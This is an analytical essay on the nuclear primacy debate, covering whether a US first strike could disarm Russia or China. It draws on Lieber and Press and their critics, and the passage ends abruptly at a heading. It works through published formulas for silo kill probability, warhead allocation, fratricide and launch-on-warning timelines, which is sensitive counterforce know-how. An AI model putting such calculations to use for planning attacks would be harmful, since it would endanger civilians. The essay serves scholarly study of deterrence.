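# The nuclear primacy debate: could the United States disarm Russia or China, and could AI make rival AI projects targetable?

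## What nuclear primacy means and where the claim came from

Nuclear primacy is a state's ability to destroy an adversary's means of nuclear retaliation in a disarming first strike, an attack made before the adversary has fired. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States already had primacy over China and was about to gain it over Russia. If they were right, the world was nearing the end of a period, begun in the early 1960s, in which no great power could start a nuclear war against another without bringing on its own destruction.

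### Strategic forces and mutual assured destruction

The debate is about strategic nuclear weapons, which have the range to strike another country's homeland. There are three kinds, and each can survive an attack in a different way.

Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are kept in underground silos or on mobile launchers. An enemy knows where the silos are, so they depend on hardness, the ability to withstand a blast. Mobile launchers are easier to destroy and are safe only while the enemy doesn't know where they are. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) also depend on concealment, which they lose in port. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive by taking off in time or scattering to many airfields. A country with all three kinds of forces has a triad, which Lieber and Press describe as insurance because a single strike, even a surprise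 one, is less likely to destroy everything. The attacker would have to hit the silos accurately, find the launchers and submarines, and catch the bombers on their runways, all within a short time.

A state that can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability. The retaliation need not be large by military standards, as long as it would destroy enough of the attacker's cities and industry to make the attack not worth launching. Strategists call the targeting of cities and industry countervalue, and the targeting of the enemy's nuclear forces counterforce. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each of two adversaries keeps a second-strike capability large enough to devastate the other.

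Many scholars credited MAD with preventing war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory of the nuclear revolution, as summarized in *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a survey of its critics, holds that nuclear weapons made military victory between nuclear-armed states impossible. On this view, states were therefore more secure and had less reason to compete for allies and territory, and arms races became pointless. Lieber and Press are among several writers who have attacked the theory in books published since 2020. MAD also had opponents during the Cold War, who complained that it protected the Soviet Union from being rolled back. Both its supporters and these opponents assumed that the stalemate was real and would last, an assumption that Lieber and Press disputed in 2006.

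### The definition and a test case

Lieber and Press define primacy as "the ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces", so that the adversary cannot retaliate. Under this definition, a country that could destroy most but not all of those forces would not have primacy. They use "first-strike capability" as a synonym.

Nuclear primacy is different from numerical superiority. Shortly before Lieber and Press's article came out, Benjamin Schwarz, a former RAND Corporation analyst, reported on their research in The Atlantic. *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy* (Schwarz 2006) put the US arsenal at more than 5,200 strategic warheads and Russia's at about 3,800. The US lead was not overwhelming, and the argument for primacy did not rest on it. A state could have a hundred times as many warheads as its rival and still lack primacy if the rival kept one submarine at sea that nobody could find.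 During the Cold War both superpowers built enormous arsenals in the hope of an advantage, but Lieber and Press judged that neither came close to a first-strike capability.

Counterforce capability comes in degrees. A state that can destroy half of its rival's silos has substantial counterforce capability but is far from primacy. Seeking more of this capability doesn't prove that a state aims to disarm a great power. The 2005 article *Counterforce Revisited* examined the Nuclear Posture Review, the George W. Bush administration's statement of nuclear policy. The review named three types of target that the United States should become better able to destroy: hardened or deeply buried facilities, chemical and biological agents, and mobile or relocatable targets. These categories include Russian silos and missile launchers, but also the bunkers and Scud-type launchers of much weaker states.

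Damage limitation is the aim of reducing the retaliation one would suffer without eliminating it. The boundary between it and primacy is harder to draw. Suppose that a first strike destroys all but three of the victim's warheads. By the definition, the attacker did not have primacy, since the victim could still retaliate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, read the primacy claim this strictly in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), taking all of Russia's launchers to mean "literally every single one". On that reading, the attacker in this example has achieved extreme damage limitation.

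Lieber and Press do not always keep to the strict reading, however. In the same article they allow that a US strike might leave its victim with "a tiny surviving arsenal", and they suggest that even a modest missile defence might then stop what was left. Three warheads would be few enough for this suggestion to apply. But if, for illustration, a defence had an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The attacker would face nearly even odds of losing at least one city.

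*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (*International Security*, 2007) contains three letters on whether that prospect would deter, by Jeffrey Lantis, Tom Sauer and James Wirtz, and a reply by Lieber and Press. Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. Lieber and Press answered that governments have often risked more than a city. This is a disagreement about what leaders will risk, so calculations of warheads and silos can't settle it. It is therefore clearer to keep "primacy" for the strict sense, call the three-warhead outcome "damage limitation", and ask separately whether limiting damage that well would leave the attacker free to act.

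### The first period of US primacy

According to Lieber and Press, the United States had held primacy once before, in the 1950s. Under its strategy of massive retaliation, it would launch an enormous nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China if a Soviet invasion of Western Europe appeared imminent. Lieber and Press stress that the United States was serious about this strategy. The highest level of government debated and approved it, and the armed forces built the weapons and trained the crews to carry it out. US leaders thought they could probably win such a war without nuclear retaliation against US territory, but they were never certain. Lieber and Press therefore use "primacy" here to mean that success was likely but not assured, which is looser than their definition suggests.

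By 1961 the position was in doubt. On July 20, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that studied the likely course and consequences of a US-Soviet nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute, has published declassified excerpts of the subcommittee's report, which estimated that a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright.

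At the peak of the same crisis, Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the United States could still launch a surprise disarming attack on the Soviet Union without suffering nuclear retaliation. Lieber and Press call this the key question. It made sense to ask even though a Soviet attack would have killed tens of millions of Americans, because primacy concerns only what a state would suffer if it struck first. A state with primacy can still be devastated if its enemy strikes first, which is one reason primacy makes crises dangerous. Some of Kennedy's staff, who thought the Pentagon's war plans catastrophic, proposed a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union if fighting broke out over Berlin. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy knew of the plan but was more interested in ways to keep nuclear weapons from being used at all.

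Lieber and Press date the end of this first primacy to a briefing on US war plans that Kennedy received in September 1963. But their footnote cites an article by the political scientist Scott Sagan on the briefing for an earlier war plan, SIOP-62, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these briefings places one on September 13, 1961. Kennedy also received a relevant presentation in 1963. In the National Security Council's *Oral Presentation* (1963), the Net Evaluation Subcommittee told him how it had gamed a series of general wars, one set for July 1 of each year from 1964 to 1968. Some began with a pre-emptive US attack and the others with a Soviet attack, and the analysts were to compare the damage to the United States, which Kennedy had asked about in 1961. The subcommittee's final report, as the National Security Archive describes it, found a "nuclear stalemate". Whichever briefing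 Lieber and Press meant, the two-year difference matters little to a claim about the early 1960s.

The United States gave up massive retaliation in the same years. Under the new doctrine, it would meet aggression with a range of conventional and nuclear options and keep an all-out nuclear attack as the last resort. Lieber and Press take the timing as evidence that doctrine depends more on the balance of forces than on the ideas of whoever is in office. They add that every later Cold War administration kept looking, without success, for a way out of MAD through more accurate missiles, missile defences and attack submarines that trailed Soviet SSBNs.

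### The two articles of 2006

Lieber and Press presented their model of a US strike on Russia at the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2005. Foreign Affairs, the Council's magazine, published a short version of the argument in its March/April 2006 issue. The full version, with the model, appeared in the spring issue of International Security as *The End of MAD?* (2006). Lieber and Press chose Russia because its arsenal was far larger and more varied than China's, which made it the harder case.

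The first of their three empirical claims was that the strategic balance had shifted so far since the Cold War that the United States was close to primacy over every other major power.

The second concerned the causes. They wrote in the Foreign Affairs article that Russia had 80 percent fewer SSBNs, 58 percent fewer ICBMs and 39 percent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union had in its last days, and that what remained was seldom ready for use. China had 18 ICBMs able to reach the United States, all unfuelled and in fixed positions. The United States had meanwhile cut its arsenal but made it more lethal. It had put the more accurate Trident II missile on its submarines, and it was fitting its Minuteman ICBMs with warheads from the retired MX missile and with guidance to match the MX's accuracy.

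The third claim was that the trend would continue, and that China would probably not have a survivable deterrent within a decade. Moscow had announced that it would cut its ICBMs by a further 35 percent by 2010, and outside experts expected the force to fall to as few as 150, from almost 1,300 in 1990. Later events could undermine this claim more easily than the others, because it depended on what Russia and China would choose to build.

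Lieber and Press also argued that Washington was seeking primacy on purpose. They pointed to a new fuze for the W-76, the warhead on most US submarine-launched missiles, which would make it more effective against silos by letting it explode at or near the ground. They reasoned that the United States already had more than a thousand warheads suitable for bunkers and caves and did not need a thousand more to deal with terrorists or small states. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, denied in a letter to Foreign Affairs that the United States deliberately gave its weapons counterforce capabilities. Sauer attributed these capabilities to bureaucratic politics, arguing that weapons laboratories and midlevel officials had defended their programmes after the Cold War and no political leader had stopped them. Podvig disagreed with Lieber and Press on much else, but in *Nuclear primacy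 again* (2006) he thought their argument was stronger than Flory's, because a capability can exist whether or not anyone intended it. He was right as far as the definition goes, since primacy depends on what a state could do.

In Lieber and Press's model, a surprise American attack had "a good chance" of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. They cautioned in the same article that this did not mean a first strike "would be guaranteed to work in reality", that any such attack would involve many uncertainties, and that it was not likely to happen. They concluded that Russia's leaders could no longer count on a survivable deterrent. A good chance of American success is enough to support that conclusion, because Russia cannot count on a deterrent that fails in the most likely case. It is not enough to show that an American president could count on success, and Lieber and Press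 did not say so. Much of the dispute that followed came from readers who thought they had.

### The premises of the claim

The United States could disarm Russia or China only if four premises hold. The fourth affects how strictly the other three must hold. The less the surviving weapons matter, the more misses, early launches and undiscovered submarines an attacker can tolerate.

1. **Warheads destroy what they are aimed at.** The missiles must work, and the warheads must land close enough to their targets to destroy even hardened silos.
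2. **The victim does not fire first.** If it detects the attack and launches its missiles before the warheads land, they fall on empty silos. Wirtz objected that Lieber and Press had assumed this possibility away, and so had granted the United States its success before the analysis began.
3. **Hidden forces are found.** Mobile launchers and submarines have to be in port or in their garrisons when the attack comes, or the attacker has to be able to track them once they leave.
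4. **What survives does not matter.** Either nothing is left, or missile defences stop what is left, or the attacker's leaders are willing to accept the loss of whatever it can still destroy.

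## The 2006 calculation of a strike on Russia

The premise about accuracy and reliability is the easiest of the four to quantify. Lieber and Press did so in their International Security article with a nuclear exchange model, which uses the forces on both sides to estimate how many of the victim's weapons would survive an attack. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, pointed out that Cold War analysts had used the same models to show that a disarming strike could not work. The inputs had changed since then, because Russia had far fewer weapons to hit and American warheads had become more accurate.

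### The targets and the attack

Lieber and Press began with Russia's delivery systems: 258 ICBMs in silos, 291 mobile ICBMs in 40 garrisons, 78 bombers, and nine SSBNs in port. They added airfields, ports and storage sites for nuclear weapons. The list came to 799 aimpoints, the spots at which an attacker directs warheads.

In the model, the United States fires 2,890 warheads at these aimpoints. Each silo receives six or seven. Silos are only a third of the aimpoints, but they receive about 1,550 to 1,800 warheads, more than half of the attack, because they are built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. A warhead can land much farther from a bomber on a runway, a submarine at a pier or a mobile launcher in its garage and still destroy it.

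Lieber and Press assumed that Russia could not fire before the warheads landed, and that its mobile missiles were in garrison and its submarines in port. Under these assumptions, the result depended only on whether enough warheads worked and landed close enough to their targets.

Critics questioned the list itself. In *Open to question*, part of an exchange that Foreign Affairs published in September 2006, Podvig (2006) objected that Lieber and Press had relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces, and he singled out their figures for the decline since Soviet times. A 58 percent fall in the number of ICBMs leaves an attacker with fewer silos to hit, but it doesn't measure the condition of the remaining missiles.

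Lantis and colleagues published letters in International Security, and of these writers Wirtz examined the model most closely. He noticed that the attack did not target Russia's fixed and mobile command posts, even though US bombers might fly several sorties and the attack might last for days. Surviving commanders could use that time to organize some retaliation. Leaving out the command posts matters only if some Russian weapons also survive, but it makes each of those weapons more dangerous.

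Wirtz also thought the attack would use up almost the whole US strategic arsenal and might leave the United States weaker than Britain, France, China or even Israel. Lieber and Press answered that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would still be available immediately, and more than 1,000 within days.

Even a successful attack would kill a great many people. In the 1980s, Barbara Levi, Frank von Hippel and William Daugherty estimated that the immediate effects of a US strike on Soviet strategic forces, with 4,108 warheads and 1,740 aimpoints, would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people. The attack Lieber and Press modelled in 2006 was smaller, so Wirtz expected casualties near the low end of that range. In 2016 Lieber and Press argued that accurate nuclear weapons allow attacks that produce almost no radioactive fallout. They presented these as new targeting strategies, so their argument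 doesn't refute Wirtz's estimate for the 2006 attack.

### The chance of destroying a silo

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Overpressure is the amount by which the pressure in this wave exceeds normal air pressure. Analysts rate the hardness of a silo by the overpressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). The lethal radius of a warhead is the greatest distance at which its explosion still produces that overpressure. Lieber and Press used a standard formula for it:

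lethal radius (nautical miles) = 2.62 × (yield ÷ hardness)^(1/3)

Here the yield, or explosive power, is in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the hardness is in psi. A warhead needs eight times the yield to double its lethal radius, because the radius grows with the cube root of the yield.

Accuracy enters through the circular error probable (CEP), the median distance by which a warhead misses its aimpoint. Half of all warheads land closer than this and half farther away. The single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead that functions properly destroys its target, is then:

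kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the probability is about 94 percent.

Against a silo with a hardness of 5,000 psi, the 455-kiloton W-88 warhead, carried on some Trident missiles, has a lethal radius of about 218 metres. With a CEP of 90 metres, its kill probability is about 0.98. The more common 100-kiloton W-76 has a lethal radius of about 132 metres and, with the same CEP, a kill probability of about 0.77. The W-88 has more than four times the yield of the W-76, but its lethal radius is only about two-thirds greater.

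Accuracy matters more than yield. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, explains that an attack's effectiveness depends on the number of warheads, multiplied by the yield to the power of two-thirds and divided by the square of the CEP. Halving the CEP therefore has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. If the 100-kiloton warhead had a CEP of 45 metres instead of 90, its kill probability would rise from 0.77 to more than 0.99.

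These figures apply only to warheads that work. Lieber and Press assumed that 80 percent would, because some missiles fail to launch or break down in flight and some warheads fail to explode. One of the smaller warheads therefore has a 62 percent chance (0.8 × 0.77) of destroying its silo, and even a perfectly accurate warhead has only an 80 percent chance, so the attack needs several warheads per silo. If each of the 258 silos were targeted with one perfectly accurate warhead, about 52 silos would survive.

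If each failure is independent of the others, the average number of surviving silos is:

surviving silos = 258 × (1 − reliability × kill probability)^(warheads per silo)

Six of the smaller warheads per silo leave about 0.8 silos standing on average. Six of the larger ones leave about 0.02.

### The results and the sensitivity tests

In the calculation for all the targets, Lieber and Press expected no Russian weapons to survive. They then tried assumptions less favourable to the United States: accuracy 20 percent worse than expected, reliability of 70 percent instead of 80, and silos 50 percent harder. The expected number of survivors was still zero in each case.

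The worked example helps show why the result is so stable and where it is weaker. The table applies the same changes to the simplified attack, which aims six identical warheads at each silo.

| Assumption | Silos surviving six 100-kiloton warheads each | Silos surviving six 455-kiloton warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m CEP, 80 percent reliability, 5,000 psi | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy 20 percent worse | 3.4 | 0.06 |
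| Reliability 70 percent | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Silos 50 percent harder | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| All three changes together | 14 | 0.8 |

Even if all three assumptions are wrong at once, an attacker with the larger warheads can still expect fewer than one survivor, while an attacker using only the smaller ones at this accuracy should expect at least one. The table shows how much Lieber and Press's result depends on the number of warheads per silo and on having warheads powerful enough for the hardest targets, though it doesn't reproduce their attack.

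An expected value of zero survivors also does not guarantee that none survive. The figure must be rounded, because the average cannot be exactly zero if every weapon has some chance of failing. Primacy in the strict sense requires complete success, so the chance of destroying every silo is a better measure of it than the average number of survivors. In the first row of the table, an average of 0.8 surviving silos means a 45 percent chance that every silo is destroyed. For the larger warheads, the chance of destroying all 258 is about 98 percent. A single surviving SS-18, the heaviest Russian missile of the time, could carry up to ten warheads.

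The formula for the lethal radius is also an approximation. The overpressure formula Snyder uses gives the 100-kiloton warhead a lethal radius of about 125 metres instead of 132, which would raise the average number of survivors from 0.8 to 1.2. Snyder also explains that a silo does not fail at one fixed overpressure. The blast from a larger weapon lasts longer, so a silo might survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton explosion but be destroyed by 1,000 psi from a one-megaton explosion. The soil and groundwater level also affect whether a silo survives.

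The US Defense Intelligence Agency therefore used a more gradual function, in which a silo may survive a warhead that lands inside the lethal radius or be destroyed by one that lands outside it. According to Snyder, some scholars have found that the simple method predicts slightly fewer surviving silos than the agency's, while others have found the two about equal. The choice of formula therefore adds little error as long as the analyst adjusts the hardness for the yield, and it matters less than the assumption that the warheads succeed or fail independently.

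### Fratricide

If an attacker sends six or seven warheads at one silo, the first explosion can destroy or deflect the others with its blast, its radiation, or the dust and debris it throws up. Strategists call this fratricide. During the Cold War, it was a strong reason to doubt that an attacker could make up for poor accuracy by sending more warheads.

In the worked example, if fratricide limited the attacker to two useful warheads per silo, the larger warhead would leave about 12 silos intact on average instead of 0.02. The smaller warhead would leave about 37 instead of 0.8.

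Lieber and Press thought that accuracy had removed the problem of fratricide. Fratricide helps the defender when a warhead explodes but misses, because the silo survives and the explosion protects it from the next warhead. An accurate warhead rarely does this. It usually either destroys the silo, so later warheads are not needed, or fails to arrive or explode, so there is no blast to harm them.

At a CEP of 90 metres, this works well for the 455-kiloton warhead in the example, which fails to function 20 percent of the time but explodes and leaves the silo intact only about 1 percent of the time. For the 100-kiloton warhead at the same CEP, the chance of an explosion that leaves the silo intact is 18 percent, almost as high as the chance of a failure, so fratricide remains a problem. An attacker could reduce it by having the larger warheads arrive first or by making the smaller ones more accurate.

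### When weapons fail together

The model calculates a silo's chance of survival by raising one warhead's chance of failure to the sixth power, because the silo survives only if all six warheads fail. This is correct only if one failure does not make another more likely. Weapons of the same type share a design, a factory, a guidance system and often the same maintenance crews, so some failures will happen together.

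Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance that a hidden fault stops every warhead of one type from exploding. If the attacker uses only that type, the attack goes as the model predicts in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two, all 258 silos survive, even if the attacker sends ten or twenty warheads at each. An average of 0.02 surviving silos does not reflect this risk of total failure.

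Guidance can go wrong in the same way. The CEP measures how widely warheads scatter, and the standard formula assumes that the scatter is centred on the target. A bias shifts this centre away from the target. It could come, for example, from small errors in the map of the earth's gravity along the flight path or from unexpected winds over the target. Test flights follow different routes from wartime flights, so they may not reveal the bias.

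If every missile in the worked example had the same bias of 100 metres, six of the smaller warheads per silo would leave an average of about 10 silos surviving instead of 0.8. The larger warheads would leave about 0.1, because their lethal radius is big enough to make up for most of the error. More powerful weapons can therefore compensate for a bias of this size, but not for a fault in the weapons themselves.

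Scholars had raised such doubts decades earlier, when the worry was a Soviet attack on American silos. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a veteran US official, used simple formulas of this kind to argue that such an attack was becoming a credible threat. Snyder recounts that critics soon found he had left out important factors. Also in 1976, John Steinbruner and Richard Garwin described in International Security the uncertainties that calculations of Minuteman's vulnerability tended to omit. In 1983 Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis, writing in Scientific American, included systematic guidance errors among the uncertainties of a pre-emptive attack. A planner can measure a missile's reliability through repeated test firings, but no state has ever fired hundreds of missiles at once at an enemy's silos.

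Wirtz objected more broadly that an assessment should not assume that US weapons "will work perfectly". Lieber and Press replied in Lantis and colleagues that this misdescribed their model, since they had tested lower reliability and accuracy extensively and published the results. They were right that the model did not assume perfect weapons. Their tests also cover one kind of shared error, because a CEP 20 percent worse than expected affects every missile in the force. But at 70 percent reliability, each weapon still fails independently of the others. The tests don't show what happens if a whole type of weapon fails, or if every missile misses in the same direction.

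An attacker can reduce this risk by aiming different types of weapon at each silo. If the attacker in the worked example aimed three warheads of each type at each silo, an average of about 2.5 silos would survive if all the smaller warheads failed, and about 14 if all the larger ones failed. The attack would still destroy most of the silos instead of none, but Russia could retaliate. An attacker who would accept a few surviving missiles could therefore succeed even if the independence assumption were wrong, but the assumption is the weakest part of the calculation for one who needs to destroy every missile.

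### Accuracy since 2006

American weapons improved after the article appeared. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that almost everything they had learned from officials and military officers since publishing it suggested they had understated the leap in US counterforce capabilities.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), another article in International Security, compared how well US missiles of 1985 and 2017 could destroy a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. It estimated that one ICBM warhead had about a 54 percent chance of destroying the silo in 1985 and more than 74 percent in 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. The change at sea was more important because submarines in 1985 were mainly a force for retaliation against softer targets, and by 2017 they could attack silos as effectively as land-based missiles could.

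The new fuze on the W-76 did much to bring this about. Lieber and Press had described it in 2006 as a device for exploding the warhead at or near the ground. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol explained it more fully in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (2017). A warhead comes down at a slant, so one that flies slightly too far passes over the silo and explodes beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still high above the target and adjusts the height at which it explodes, so a warhead that would have overshot can explode in the air close enough to destroy the silo. The missile scatters its warheads as widely as before, but more of them explode within range of the silo.

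Kristensen and colleagues estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the US ballistic missile force. This figure is for the force as a whole, since no single warhead's chance of success can exceed 100 percent. They also estimated that all submarine warheads could destroy hard targets by 2017, up from about a fifth a decade earlier. The fuze strengthens the 100-kiloton warheads, which were the weaker part of the attack in the 2006 calculation. It also makes fratricide less of a problem, because fewer warheads explode without destroying the target silo. But the more warheads depend on one type of fuze, the more damage a hidden fault in it could do.

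Kristensen, in *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, summarized the article's conclusion that other nuclear powers would increasingly see US submarines as first-strike weapons. Submarines at sea had been the classic retaliatory force because they could survive an attack but, before the super-fuze, could not easily disarm an opponent.

The number of warheads fell as they improved. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, of which about 1,770 are deployed. About 970 of these are on submarine-launched missiles, 400 are on ICBMs, 300 are at bomber bases, and 100 are tactical bombs in Europe. The other 1,930 are in storage.

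The strike modeled in 2006 used 2,890 warheads, over 1,100 more than the United States now deploys. Assigning six warheads to each of 258 silos would take 1,548, more than the roughly 1,370 on all US ballistic missiles. Better accuracy can make up for only part of the shortfall. With perfect accuracy and 80 percent reliability, three warheads per silo would leave about two silos intact on average, and four would leave about 0.4. Four per silo would take 1,032 warheads, three-quarters of those on US missiles, and the attacker would also need warheads for garrisons, airfields and ports. An attacker that could see which missiles had failed in flight could replace them and use fewer warheads, but this would give Russia more time to launch from the remaining silos.

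Russia's forces have also changed since 2006, so these figures only test the old plan against the new US force. The United States could also enlarge that force. The New START treaty, which limited both sides' deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Kristensen and colleagues think that each country could load several hundred stored warheads onto its launchers. Russia could do this in response, but adding warheads to its existing silo missiles would not increase the number of silos the United States had to hit.

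In 2016 Lieber and Press wrote that the technology behind this accuracy was within reach of Russia, China, Pakistan and other states. Snyder notes that after years of alarm about its vulnerable silos during the Cold War, the United States did nothing significant to protect them, partly because their vulnerability did not make the whole arsenal vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to Russia as long as some of its launchers and submarines stay hidden.

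### Conventional weapons against silos

In 2016 Lieber and Press argued that policy should not rely on highly accurate conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones, even if accuracy matters much more than yield. The GBU-57, the most powerful US conventional bomb, explodes with the force of only three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the least powerful US nuclear weapon. They argued that a conventional weapon must hit a hardened target directly, while a nuclear weapon leaves more room for the errors that bad weather, jamming or air defences could cause.

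Snyder disputes the need for a direct hit. His study covers two US cruise missiles with warheads that penetrate the ground before exploding: the Tomahawk, launched from ships and submarines, and the JASSM, launched from aircraft. He could not use the overpressure formulas for them because a conventional explosion produces a much shorter pressure pulse than a nuclear one, and because the data on pressures very close to a conventional explosion are poor.

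Snyder instead started from how a nuclear explosion disables a silo, which he thinks is mainly by shaking the ground. The missile inside hangs on a shock isolation system, and it is disabled if the ground moves more than the system can absorb. Because the details of these systems are secret, he calculated how much ground motion a nuclear blast would cause at the limit of a silo's hardness, and then the greatest distance at which a buried conventional explosion would cause comparable motion. He used that distance as the lethal radius in the usual formula for kill probability.

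For a CEP of about three metres, Snyder found kill probabilities "typically well above 90%", comparable to those of US nuclear missiles. He is sceptical of the simpler idea of punching through the silo's door, because he thinks present missiles are not quite accurate enough and that extra shielding, a layer of soil or a cage of wires might defeat them.

If Snyder is right, many more weapons can threaten silos than nuclear warheads alone, and some of them belong to US allies without nuclear weapons. But the kill probability applies only to a missile that reaches the silo and performs as expected. The lethal radius is so small that modest errors matter. A weapon with a 90 percent kill probability at a CEP of three metres would fall to about 44 percent if jamming doubled the CEP to six. For a nuclear warhead, three more metres would make almost no difference. Lieber and Press's point about room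 for error therefore still holds, even if their claim about direct hits is wrong.

Speed also limits the use of these missiles in a surprise attack. Both are subsonic, so a missile fired from 1,500 kilometres away would take more than an hour to arrive, and Russia might notice if hundreds were on the way. In a nuclear attack, they would help most by freeing nuclear warheads for other targets. In a conventional war already under way, they could also destroy silos gradually without any state having used a nuclear weapon.

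### Whether the United States sought primacy

Lieber and Press used the number of warheads that would receive the W-76 fuze to infer why Washington wanted it. They could not have inferred this from the fuze's physics alone.

The official denials appeared in *Nuclear Exchange* (2006), by Flory, Payne and colleagues, the set of letters in Foreign Affairs that included Podvig's. Flory, replying for the Defense Department, began by complaining that the essay contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity" that the department had to correct the record. Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist who had served in the Pentagon under George W. Bush, also denied that the United States was seeking primacy.

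Similar assurances continued under Barack Obama. Kristensen (2016), in *Nuclear Modernization, Enhanced Military Capabilities, and Strategic Stability*, quoted Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, as saying "We seek no new military capabilities in our nuclear forces." Kristensen contrasted such statements with the effects of the programmes that extended the life of old warheads. Officials had presented the work on the W-76 as a matter of safety and reliability, yet the new fuze made the warhead much better at destroying silos. An official could call this maintaining an existing weapon, but a Russian planner would see a new threat. The denials are therefore poor evidence of what the weapons could do. They are somewhat better evidence of motive, although a government that wanted a first-strike capability would have good reason to deny it.

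In his letter in Lantis and colleagues, Sauer offered a motive that required no plan for primacy. He described how the nuclear weapons establishment had survived the end of the Cold War. Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's first defense secretary, wanted deep cuts in the arsenal, but midlevel officials did not give him proposals for them. His assistant secretary Ashton Carter kept trying after Aspin resigned, and officials with allies in Congress defeated him too. The yearly budget of the weapons laboratories rose from $4 billion to $6.4 billion in the second half of the 1990s, which was part of what they received for supporting the treaty banning nuclear tests. Sauer also asked why a government pursuing primacy would help Russia protect its nuclear weapons or propose to work with it on missile defense.

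His history explains well why the laboratories kept their money and the arsenal stayed large. It explains less well why so many of the improvements helped against hard targets, since the laboratories could have spent the money on other things. The United States could also want to be able to destroy Russia's missiles even while helping Russia guard its warheads against theft.

Lieber and Press replied that Sauer had also misread the Cold War, whose huge arsenals he had cited as irrational "overkill" produced by the same bureaucratic forces. They argued that the weapons looked excessive only if their sole task was to destroy cities. US forces also had to support NATO in Europe and be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before these could fire, and late in the Cold War neither superpower had enough weapons to destroy the other's nuclear forces in this way. Lantis agreed with them that US policy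 was deliberate but attributed it to the Bush administration. They objected that earlier administrations had pursued the same goal throughout the Cold War. That long record is stronger evidence than the fuze alone, because it doesn't depend on guessing the purpose of one component. It shows a lasting wish to be able to attack nuclear forces, though that could fall well short of a plan to disarm Russia completely.

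By 2016 Lieber and Press had revised this part of their argument. They now wrote that the United States was seeking "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction by any means, including nuclear weapons, missile defence, submarine hunting, surveillance, cyber attacks and conventional strikes. They observed that officials working on regional wars did not find this controversial, because the Pentagon openly planned to "defeat WMD" if deterrence failed.

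The new version is easier to defend but is weaker evidence about Russia. A government that expects to fight North Korea has an obvious reason to destroy North Korean missiles, and much of the same equipment would be useful against a great power. In their 2026 survey, Kristensen and colleagues describe a US strategic war plan directed at Russia, China, North Korea and Iran together. A 2019 revision reportedly made conventional weapons an equal part of the plan. Kristensen and colleagues also report work on a prototype nuclear weapon, due for completion in 2029, that appears to be meant for hard and deeply buried targets. All four countries have such targets, so the programme, like the W-76 fuze, does little to settle the dispute over intent.

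## Surprise, warning time and alerted forces

The 2006 calculation depended on Russia being at its peacetime level of alert and unable to fire in time. The attack could fail if either assumption was wrong. If Russia had already dispersed its launchers and submarines, it could absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. Even without dispersing them, it could launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, so that even accurate warheads would hit empty silos.

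### The time available

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after detecting an attack and before it lands. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), by Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command systems, and the editor Chen Yali, is one of the fullest replies to Lieber and Press. It recounts how both superpowers came to depend on launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s. A land-based missile took 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to detect the attack, decide and fire. Submarines near the enemy's coast could strike in 15 minutes or somewhat less, but their warheads could not destroy hardened silos. Russian silos became vulnerable to submarine-launched missiles in the 1990s, when the Trident II entered service.

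Lieber and Press concluded that Russia could no longer fire in time. In their timeline, the technical steps of a launch take 7 to 13 minutes, and the whole sequence takes 10 to 15. Russia's leaders would therefore have two or three minutes to decide whether the attack was real and how to respond.

Lieber and Press thought Russia might get even less warning. It relied on ground radars to detect missiles from submarines, and its radar network had a gap facing the Pacific. In the Foreign Affairs article, they wrote that if American submarines fired through this gap, Russia's leaders "probably would not know of the attack until the warheads detonated".

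In a reply to Podvig on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Lieber and Press suggested using Trident missiles from submarines in the Pacific against targets east of Moscow. B-2 stealth bombers and the AGM-129, a cruise missile designed to be hard to see on radar, would attack western Russia. But bombers and cruise missiles take hours to cover a distance that a ballistic missile covers in minutes, so the aircraft would have to be on their way long before the submarines fired. If Russia detected even one aircraft or cruise missile, it could gain far more warning than its radars would give it of a Trident.

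### Podvig's objections

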